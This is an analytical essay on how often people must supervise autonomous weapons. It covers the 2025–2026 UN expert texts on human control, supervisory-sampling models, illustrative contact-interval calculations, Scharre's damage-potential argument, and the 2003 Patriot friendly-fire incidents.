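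The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't define an unacceptable risk, so two careful commanders could apply it to the same mission and choose intervals of ten minutes and three hours. McFarland acknowledges that quantifying the requirement is the harder task. A critic could add that civilians, like those around the farmhouse, have no say in the risk. But existing law already requires commanders to decide which precautions are feasible and what harm would be excessive, so some judgement of this kind is unavoidable. McFarland's approach at least requires them to make that judgement about the time after release too.

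How often a person must intervene also depends on what counts as one attack, because the duty to take precautions applies to each attack. Suppose a weapon patrols a road all night and destroys three vehicles. If the whole patrol is one attack, the commander can make the required judgements when releasing the weapon. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must be able to judge each one, either in advance or at the time. Additional Protocol I forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. By analogy, a commander could hardly release a weapon over a whole city for a week and call it one attack. The treaty gives much less guidance about vehicles on an open road. States could settle more about the frequency of contact by agreeing on the size of an attack than by agreeing on another adjective to describe human control.

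### Proposals for graded control

Some writers want rules that set different levels of human control for different situations. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose such rules in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), building on a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person deliberates about each target before starting an attack. At the second, the person picks from a list of targets that software suggests. At the third, the software picks the target and the person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the attack goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. At the fifth, no person is involved.

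Amoroso and Tamburrini then propose "if–then" rules that states would agree on internationally. The "if" part describes the mission, the surroundings and the weapon, and the "then" part gives the minimum level of human control. The strictest levels apply by default, and a weapon may operate with less supervision only if a rule allows it. For example, a defensive system that fires only at incoming objects, such as missiles, might need only a human veto.

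A year earlier, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues had instead divided the means of control into three types, which a commander can combine, in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC.

| Type of control | Examples | For the armed sentry |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon's use | Target types, duration, area, a way to deactivate it | Two engagements, armoured vehicles only, until 05:12 |
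| On the surroundings | Barriers, warnings, places without civilians | A roadblock that turns civilian cars away 2 km before the bridge |
| Through people and the machine | Supervision, the ability to step in | A radio link and someone awake to answer it |

A commander can make up for weakness in one type of control with another, as the landmine protocol allowed with fences and guards. With the roadblock in place, a lawyer would worry less about a sentry that nobody could contact for an hour. If refugees got around the roadblock, the platoon would again need radio contact with the sentry.

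With if-then rules, an officer can know before a mission that a veto isn't enough, and an investigator can determine afterwards whether the officer broke a rule. But someone has to decide in advance which rule covers each situation, and the situation can change during a mission. A ship that switches on its missile defence in the open sea may sail under an airliner's route an hour later. The SIPRI–ICRC scheme handles such changes better because the commander can adjust any of the controls, but it doesn't specify which combinations are good enough.

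Neither scheme specifies how often a person must be in contact with the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini's comes closer, because its approval and veto modes both require contact at each engagement. But its levels don't establish how long a person then needs to judge a target.

### The December 2025 draft

In 2025 the chair of the group of government experts in Geneva asked delegations which factors should determine the "amount and timing" of human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The chair also asked whether control could be indirect in some cases, for instance if people exercised it before the system selected a target.

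GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as of that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures states should take to ensure it. Several of these measures affect how much contact a weapon needs with people.

| Measure in the draft | Effect on contact |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake alone | A weapon that reaches a limit needs a person before it can go further |
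| No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through learning during the mission | A weapon that cannot reach anyone must keep its old limits |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralizes the weapon | A weapon with a timer may need no link at all |
| A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | Fewer changes are likely to require a new instruction |

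The limit on engagements works even when the contact interval turns out longer than planned. A weapon that may attack twice before someone renews its permission can make at most two wrong attacks, whether it is out of contact for ten minutes or ten hours. A time limit alone does not cap the number of wrong attacks, because a fast weapon can attack many targets in ten minutes.

The words "and/or" matter most for the frequency of contact because they let a state choose between a weapon that people can switch off and one that switches itself off, much as the mine treaties did. The text also gives no figure for "timely", which might mean two seconds for a gun that misidentifies an airliner and half a day for a slow undersea vehicle.

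Another paragraph of the draft would have prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This implies a maximum interval between human checks, though the draft doesn't use that term. A commander who knows that a road is free of civilians at 22:00 can predict the effects of an attack at 22:10 fairly well. By 08:00, when people are driving to work, the commander can no longer rely on that prediction unless someone has checked the road again.

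### What the September 2026 report kept

By July 2026 the experts had a draft of their final report, and supporters of firm rules mainly wanted to protect it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked states to retain four of them: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

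The negotiations became harder in the last week. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair then moved four paragraphs, including those on human control, to an informal meeting that evening, because delegations regarded them as one package. The next day the chair stopped the clock to let delegates finish, which is why the report is dated 4 September although the session ended in the early hours of the 5th.

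According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report from the UN talks affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

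Some of the practical detail was also lost. A week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. France said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a weapon ordered to stop at 05:12 might extend its own patrol, so the loss directly affects contact between people and the weapon.

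Others were more satisfied at the same meeting. The United States called the paragraphs on control and human judgement a critical advance. Italy welcomed the recognition that people can exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly, which seems to answer the chair's question from 2025. If indirect control is enough, a commander can exercise it through the orders given before release. The chair, the United States, France and Italy described the text without mentioning any required interval between contacts.

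Readers checking a weapon against the text should confirm which version they have. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two rolling texts and two draft reports from the final ten months alongside the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). A clause about deactivation in one of the drafts shows only what states discussed.

The new definition also makes it harder to decide where a person must be able to intervene. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition covers weapons and components merely "operating together", while earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one radar may detect a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire at it. The combination can change from one engagement to the next and may be impossible to determine in advance. An operator may stop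 one launcher without stopping the attack, because the computer can pass the target to another.

### Who should decide how much contact is enough

Türkiye stated its interpretation of the report a few hours before the experts adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the text to allow weapons to act within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

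Türkiye is right about constant control, but the drafts did not require it. A rule requiring it would ban homing missiles that armed forces have used lawfully for decades. However, many levels of control lie between constant and none, and the statement doesn't indicate which a commander should choose. The term "self-protection" needs particular care because it could mean that a drone turns away from gunfire or that it shoots back at whoever fired.

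At the September meeting, Russia's delegate accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

The practical argument for Russia's position is sound. A contact interval that suits a gun on a ship would make no sense for a submarine drone, and the people who operate a weapon usually know it best. States could also meet a universal number without exercising any human control. If the rule were one contact an hour, a state could have its weapons send an automatic "all well" signal every hour to an operator who never looked at it. But states tend to keep their methods secret, so outsiders would see only the result of an attack and could not judge whether the control behind it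 had been reasonable.

In its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the United States argued that machines should help carry out what commanders and operators intend. On this view, more contact between operator and weapon isn't always better, because an operator who approves every strike by reflex contributes almost no judgement. A weapon that reliably does what a careful commander planned may not need an operator's approval at all.

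This argument is strongest when the intention is narrow and the weapon predictable. It is much weaker when the order is broad, because a weapon can carry out a reckless order exactly as its commander intended. The United States would reply, correctly, that existing law already forbids such an order. But the intention standard then adds little to the protection of civilians, and their protection depends mainly on how well commanders apply the general rules under pressure. The standard also assumes that the weapon will interpret the intention correctly, which Shattuck and Woods found difficult even for trained officers.

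The ICRC would rather restrict what autonomous weapons can target. It wants a ban on those that target people, and would limit the rest to things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is far less likely to change status than a civilian bus carrying troops, which is a lawful target only while the military is using it. If the troops get off and schoolchildren get on before the strike, a weapon acting on the earlier information attacks a civilian object.

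This proposal reduces the need for contact without setting a frequency. If the facts that made a target lawful rarely change, a weapon can go longer without an update. When the target is a person, those facts can change in a second, as when a soldier is wounded or raises both hands. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, who doubts that machines can read such signals as a human does. If Haines is right, only a person watching each engagement could prevent unlawful attacks on people, and that requirement would remove most of the benefit of making the weapon autonomous.

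The limits would have a military disadvantage, because a force under attack by infantry could not use an autonomous gun against the attackers, even on a battlefield that civilians left months ago. Targets that are military "by nature" also aren't always right to attack, because a tank crew can surrender and an ally can capture the tank. The ICRC claims only that such targets carry a significantly lower risk.

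Human Rights Watch supports the ban on targeting people and also wants firm operational limits on scale, time and space. Such limits are easier to check than intentions. An investigator can compare a log with an order that allowed two engagements in one hour, but no log records whether the commander's judgement was "appropriate". States that oppose detailed limits could reasonably answer that a badly chosen limit may be worse than none, for example if a patrol boat's permission expires in the middle of a missile attack. A treaty could make expiry times firm without making them universal by requiring every commander to choose one before releasing a weapon. This would meet part of Russia's concern and still give investigators something to check.

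### The mandate to 2028

The review conference that was supposed to decide what to do with the report met from 16 November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55% of its 128 members. The convention works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. WGCU notes that states used this method to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but banned anti-personnel mines only after frustrated governments took the talks elsewhere. The United States came to the conference with a proposal to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

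The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on The Guardian's, mainly blames Russia, which obstructed the talks from the first day, but adds that the United States also hesitated to commit to a binding protocol. WGCU listed France and Germany among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 listed them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

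Under the surviving mandate, states have two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Anews that postponing a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Supporters of the slower approach can point out that existing law still applies in the meantime.

That law makes an investigator's case difficult to prove. If a weapon struck a civilian bus after nine hours out of contact, the length of that gap would not in itself break any rule. The investigator would have to show that the weapon exceeded a limit in its orders, that the commander should never have released it with those orders, or that the commander should have expected a change within nine hours that would require updating the weapon.

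## Working out how often a person must be in contact

Calculation can help determine whether a commander should have expected a change within nine hours. McFarland treats human intervention as a way of managing risk but does not quantify it. Engineers and psychologists who study how people supervise machines have worked on such calculations since the 1950s, mostly for cockpits, factories and mobile robots.

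The contact interval is the time a weapon acts between contacts with a person. It should be short if the situation changes quickly, if the order left many details unspecified, or if the weapon can do great harm before anyone stops it. It can be longer if each contact takes up much of an operator's attention, uses scarce radio capacity or reveals where the weapon is.

### How often to look at something that changes

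The psychologist John Senders studied how people divide their attention among instruments. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from a result in communication theory. Any fluctuating signal is a mixture of slower and faster cycles. If the fastest has a frequency of *W* cycles per second, an observer must look at least 2*W* times per second, or twice per cycle, to reconstruct the signal.

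Suppose supply trucks cross a bridge at the start of every hour and the road is empty at half past. An observer who looks once an hour, at half past, will always report an empty road. Looking every 30 minutes would reveal the trucks. If a patrol also passes every ten minutes, the observer needs to look every five minutes, but only when the patrol matters to the order.

In Senders and colleagues' model, each look lasts *K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C* seconds, where *A* is the typical size of the fluctuations, *E* is the error the observer can accept, *K* is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and *C* is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Halving the acceptable error therefore adds *K* seconds to every look. An observer who looks more than twice per cycle gets less new information from each look but still spends *C* seconds moving the eyes each time, so looking takes more time in total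 and the observer learns no more.

In Senders's experiments, students watched four dials that moved at different speeds. *Expectancy or Salience*, a later replication, reports that the attention each dial received rose almost in proportion to its speed. It also found that conspicuous dials attract attention. An operator may therefore watch the weapon with the brightest icon even when another weapon's surroundings are changing faster.

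Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most real observers only check whether a signal has left an acceptable range, rather than reconstructing it. They look again once the chance that it has left the range grows too large, so the right interval between checks depends on the last reading. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could reach the edge of its permitted area in 20 seconds if it is 200 metres away, but would need more than eight minutes if it is 5 kilometres away.

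The twice-per-cycle rule is little help with a truce, which doesn't follow a cycle. To plan for such events, a commander has to estimate how likely they are and weigh that against the drawbacks of checking.

### Weighing a look against its cost

In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a procedure for choosing how long a supervisor should wait between looks. At each look, the supervisor resets the machine's controls using the best information available. Those settings become less suitable over time, but each look carries a penalty. Before knowing what the next look will reveal, the supervisor estimates its likely worth for each possible waiting time and picks the waiting time with the best overall result.

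A much simpler version, which is not Sheridan's own, shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose events that make an order out of date occur λ times an hour on average, a weapon acting on an outdated order does harm worth *h* per hour, and each contact costs *c*. With contacts *T* hours apart, the contacts cost *c*/*T* per hour. The chance of an event in any one interval is about λ*T*, and the weapon then acts on the old order for half the interval on average, so the expected harm is about *h*λ*T*/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

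*T* = √(2*c* / *h*λ).

If an event makes the current order outdated every 8 hours, and following an outdated order for an hour does 100 times as much harm as making one contact, the best interval between contacts is 24 minutes. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, the best interval is about two and a half minutes. If each contact does four times as much harm, the best interval doubles.

The value of λ depends on how much the order left open. If the sentry's order already covers ambulances and returning patrols, their arrival doesn't make it out of date. A vague order raises λ because a person must interpret more of what happens on the road.

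This calculation is weak because it weighs civilian deaths against radio time, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. A commander can avoid this comparison by first deciding what chance of the weapon acting on an outdated order is tolerable, then working out the interval between contacts from that.

Whether that interval is practical still depends on how much radio capacity the contact uses and how much it helps an enemy find the weapon. Continuous video uses a lot of capacity, but Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS paper, expects that a drone could send a picture of a target and its surroundings for approval at fairly low bandwidth. Transmitting also lets an enemy locate the sender, which is a serious risk for a submarine drone in hiding but matters little for a ship whose radar is already on. Receiving messages reveals much less, so a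 hidden weapon could receive a recall or a new limit every few minutes and report only twice a day, though its commander wouldn't know whether the messages had arrived.

People don't weigh the burden of checking against the risk of error very well. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and chose when to look at it, with a penalty for each look and each error. They tended to avoid long waits even when the best strategy required them. This habit wastes some attention but is fairly safe when an operator has only one weapon to supervise. If there are several, an operator who keeps checking one neglects the others.

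### Neglect time

In robotics, neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured how often a person must be in contact with a robot by having forty students guide simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software made that robot wait 5 to 60 seconds while the student drove a second robot or did arithmetic. Crandall and colleagues scored performance as the robot's progress towards its goal, divided by the most progress it could have made at top speed.

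Some students steered the robot with a joystick, some told it what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds alone, robots that had been given a series of points were still working at about 40% of capacity. The others had stopped or almost stopped making progress.

To get a neglect time from such results, someone has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. If that is 40%, the robot with a series of points has a neglect time of about 30 seconds in that maze. The person has to turn back to the robot sooner, because performance can keep falling while they work out what it has been doing. If that takes 10 seconds, they must turn back after 20 seconds. Clutter and extra junctions shorten the neglect time.

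A smaller trial used a real robot in a condemned building, with eight participants who played Tetris as the distraction. Performance again declined less under neglect with the series of points, but its best level was lower than with junction-by-junction orders. Crandall and colleagues attribute this largely to the robot's imprecise estimate of its own position, so points on the map didn't always match the right places on the floor.

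Both trials suggest that a person can stay away longer when the order covers more of the task, at least while the machine is tracking its position correctly. But they are a poor guide to how often a person must contact a weapon, because neglect time describes average performance. The average falls when a robot takes a wrong turn and loses a few seconds, but it would hardly change if a weapon worked perfectly for six hours and then attacked a bus. The threshold for a weapon should be a chance of serious error, which is much harder to measure. Testers would need about 3,000 hours without such an error to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 hours.

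### An illustrative contact interval

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that events that would make the sentry's order out of date, such as a truce or a column of refugees, come on average once in 8 hours, at random and at a constant rate. The chance that at least one has occurred by *T* hours after the last contact is

1 − exp(−*T*/8).

To keep this chance at a chosen level *p*, the platoon must make contact every −8 ln(1 − *p*) hours. That is about every 25 minutes for 5% and every 5 minutes for 1%. The interval is proportional to the average time between events.

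| Average time between events | Interval for a 5% chance | Interval for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 8 hours | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1 week | 8 hours 37 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The weapon that struck a bus had been out of contact for nine hours. If events that make an order out of date came once every 8 hours on average, there was a 68% chance that its order was out of date by then. If they came once a week, the chance was about 5%.

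The 5% applies to each interval separately. Between 22:00 and 05:12, the chance of at least one event is 59%, however often the platoon calls. More frequent calls only shorten the time the sentry spends acting on the old order. With a call every 25 minutes, that time averages about 12 minutes. Without calls, it could be most of the night.

The interval also has to include the time a contact takes. If the sentry's picture takes two minutes to reach someone who can judge it, and the decision and reply take another three, the five-minute interval is used up, so the platoon might as well supervise the sentry continuously.

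### Why the rate is hard to know

A commander rarely has enough observations to estimate the rate. Suppose the platoon has watched the bridge for 24 hours and nothing has happened that would have changed the order. If such events really came once every 8 hours on average, about one day in twenty would still pass without one, so the platoon can't rule out that rate with much confidence. It would need three quiet weeks to support an estimate of once a week equally well, and a front line may move several times in that period.

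The rate isn't constant either. Most of the night's risk at the bridge might fall in the hour before dawn, when people start to travel. If the one event expected in 8 hours will almost certainly happen in that hour, the 5% interval for the hour is 3 minutes, and the 25 minutes calculated from the average rate is far too long. One event can also cause others, as when shelling sends refugees and then ambulances down the same road.

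An enemy can also choose when to act. If the platoon calls at fixed times and the enemy learns them, the enemy can begin a deception just after one call and have until the next for it to work. Irregular contact reduces that advantage, but it doesn't help if the enemy jams the link as it attacks, because the attack makes the order out of date just as contact fails.

Faults inside the weapon are no easier to predict. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will inevitably fail, given enough time. The frequency of these failures often can't be predicted accurately. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not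 revealed how it would affect the software.

The calculation is still useful as long as the commander starts from a pessimistic rate and revises it when conditions change. Writing the assumed rate into the order would help, because an investigator could then ask whether it was reasonable to expect one change a day on that road.

### Operational risk

How often a person must be in contact depends on both the chance that an order has gone out of date and the damage the weapon could do before the next contact, which is far greater for some weapons than others. Scharre separates the probability that a weapon fails from its damage potential, which is the harm it could do before a person can correct it. A failure means any behaviour that the operator didn't intend, whether caused by a software bug, an enemy's deception or a change in the surroundings.

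Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to intervene. Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that the same targeting fault makes each one mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | Likely extent of the damage |
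|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that a person launches at a known or likely radar | About 4½ minutes of flight, narrow field of view | One wrong target, after which the operator stops launching |
| Harpy, the loitering munition | Over 2½ hours across a wide area | One wrong target for each Harpy in the air, which people may be unable to recall |
| Drone that needs approval for each target | Wide area, but each missile goes to an approved target | One stray missile before the operator halts the attack |
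| Drone that attacks without approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

Scharre adds that the number of weapons matters, since a flaw shared by every copy could make them all fail at once.

How much regular contact can limit wrong attacks depends on how many attacks a weapon can make between contacts, as a worst case with invented numbers shows. A slow ground vehicle carries two rounds and can attack once every 30 minutes. If it starts attacking the wrong targets and a person stops it at the next contact, no more than 25 minutes later, it makes one wrong attack. A swarm of 50 drones, each carrying four munitions and able to attack every two minutes, uses all 200 munitions within six minutes, so contact every 25 minutes comes too late to prevent any of the attacks. Contact every 5 minutes still allows 150 wrong attacks, and contact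 every minute allows 50.

For the swarm, limiting the number of attacks reduces the possible wrong attacks more than shortening the interval between contacts does. A limit of one attack per drone still allows 50 wrong attacks. Setting a limit of two for the whole swarm reduces that to two, but the drones then need a reliable way to share the count.

Even with constant contact, people may not understand a failure in time to correct it. Scharre gives the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators were in the control room throughout, with some 2,000 alarms around them. They took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. Correcting a weapon likewise takes the wait until the next contact plus the time the operator needs to find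 out what is wrong and get a new order through.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from semi-autonomous ones, and advises armed forces to keep a person involved where possible. A defender of autonomy can object that this argument compares the size of failures and largely ignores how often they happen. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. If a swarm failed on one mission in 1,000 and made 200 wrong attacks each time, it would average 0.2 wrong attacks per mission. A crew that approved one wrong target every four missions would do slightly worse, averaging 0.25.

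The average doesn't distinguish many small errors from one enormous one. An army can learn from one small error before making the next, but two hundred wrong attacks within six minutes could start a war. That is a good reason to give damage potential more weight than it has in the average, especially during a crisis. The argument is weaker for a ship under missile attack, which can't wait for a person to respond.

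### Contact rates at sea and on the road

Measured rates of contact would help check these calculations, but the public record consists mostly of figures for how far or how long vessels sailed autonomously. Under the Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, the Pentagon converted commercial vessels to sail themselves. The US Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) reports that one of them, Nomad, travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, 98% of them in autonomous mode. *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz* (Lopez, 2021) reports that an earlier voyage of more than 4,700 nautical miles by its sister vessel, Ranger, was about 97% autonomous. In the exercise that followed, Ranger sailed itself for more than 130 hours, about 98% of its time under way. The US Navy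 reported that the two vessels had covered 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode by the time the Pentagon handed them over.

These percentages measure who was steering. On both long voyages, sailors ashore commanded the mission throughout and could have been watching every minute of the autonomous 98%. Seapower's *SCO Plans for Overlord USV Transfer to Navy in January* quotes the programme manager's aim of "supervised autonomy". The other 2%, about 88 nautical miles for Nomad, doesn't show how often the software needed help. Roughly half of that distance was in the Panama Canal, where, according to the same article, regulations required a skeleton crew to navigate manually.

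How often a person must be in contact depends heavily on what counts as contact, as descriptions of an earlier vessel show. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed it to follow quiet submarines over thousands of miles. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) states that it would operate under "sparse remote supervisory control", while Breaking Defense reported that the agency envisaged constant human supervision. Both can be true, because a person would only plan the mission, give general orders such as an area to sweep for submarines, and answer if another ship called by radio. Orders would therefore be rare even if someone was always watching. Both accounts describe what the designers intended, and neither gives a measured rate.

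Newer vessels stay at sea longer. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* reports that a Navy T38 Devil Ray boat spent 192 hours at sea off California without a crew or escort, travelling about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific. That endurance figure doesn't measure how often people on shore exchanged messages with the boat. DARPA designed its ship Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, a Navy drone boat was deploying for the first time.

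Driverless taxis offer a civilian comparison because their operators employ people to help cars that can't decide what to do. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that people were assisting its cars remotely 2–4% of the time, and the company told CNBC that a car needed help every four to five miles. At 15 miles an hour, that is every 16 to 20 minutes. Cruise's owner, General Motors, has since closed the service, and later cars may need help less often. Cruise's share of time with remote help is close to Nomad's manual share, but much of Nomad's manual travel was in a single canal, whereas Cruise's cars needed help every few miles. The percentage of time in autonomous mode therefore can't be used to work out how often a person must be in contact.

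Such figures show that software can steer a ship across open water for days and that crowded places require more human involvement, but they are weak evidence about weapons. A taxi can usually stop and wait for an answer when its software can't resolve a situation, and its operators soon hear about a collision. If a weapon's software misidentifies a truck with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help, so a low rate of requests could mean either that it makes few mistakes or that it doesn't detect them. The ships and taxis also weren't choosing targets, and no enemy was trying to mislead them.

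A commander could learn more from a log of an exercise with simulated targets and a team playing the enemy. For each contact between a person and the weapon, the log would need to record who started it, how long the answer took and whether the answer changed the order. It would also need to list the events that should have led to a contact but didn't, which only observers on the ground could report.

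## Choosing between approval, veto and waiting for the machine to ask

Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a commander has to decide whether the weapon or its operators will start each exchange, and what the weapon does if no answer comes. Suppose the armed sentry at the bridge detects an armoured vehicle at 02:00. In approval mode, it sends the platoon a picture and waits for a yes. In veto mode, it sends the picture with a countdown and fires when the countdown ends unless the platoon stops it. The platoon could also let the sentry engage anything its order clearly covers and call only about the rest, such as an armoured vehicle with a red cross on its side.

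| | Approval | Veto | The machine asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon sends | The target, its surroundings and the proposed action | The same, and the time left | What the order doesn't cover, and the choices |
| The person sends | A yes for that target | A no | A new instruction |
| Time to answer | Until the target leaves or stops being worth attacking | The countdown, minus transmission time | As long as the order allows |
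| If nobody answers | It holds fire | It fires | It follows the default in its order |

Transmission delays can use up much of the time allowed for a veto. If the picture takes two seconds to reach the operator and the veto takes one second to return, the operator has only seven seconds of a ten-second countdown in which to decide.

An operator's silence in veto mode is also hard to interpret afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this kind of oversight as a process that reaches a decision by default, which the person can only prevent, change or override. If the sentry fires, its log looks the same whether the operator studied the picture and agreed or was asleep. Requiring the operator to acknowledge each picture would help, but if the weapon waits for that acknowledgement, it is nearly in approval mode.

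Letting an autonomous sentry decide when to ask for human input frees the operator for most of the night. But if the sentry mistakes a red cross for a patch of paint, it can fire without asking, and the platoon will learn of the mistake only afterwards.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the accidents.

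Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's semi-automatic mode is an approval mode and its automatic mode is a veto mode. In both, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

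The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent the aircraft a coded challenge and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had about one minute to decide,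 and they fired. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people another chance to check the target. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

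In the Tornado case, a crew approved a wrong target with too little information, while the director in the F/A-18 case in effect gave approval without knowing it. "Ready" had one meaning for the director and another in the system. Shattuck and Woods' officers had a similar problem with "delay", but in the F/A-18 case no subordinate had to interpret the word before the missile could launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot also engaged two coalition aircraft by mistake. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these were two of only 11 engagements, or 18%. An operator deciding whether to fire needs this figure rather than the rate per flight, one in 20,500, which makes the system look almost infallible.

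The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". It also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

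The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and in 2013 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E) still judged that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

The Patriot crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect, and was described as coming from either an AI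 or a human analyst.

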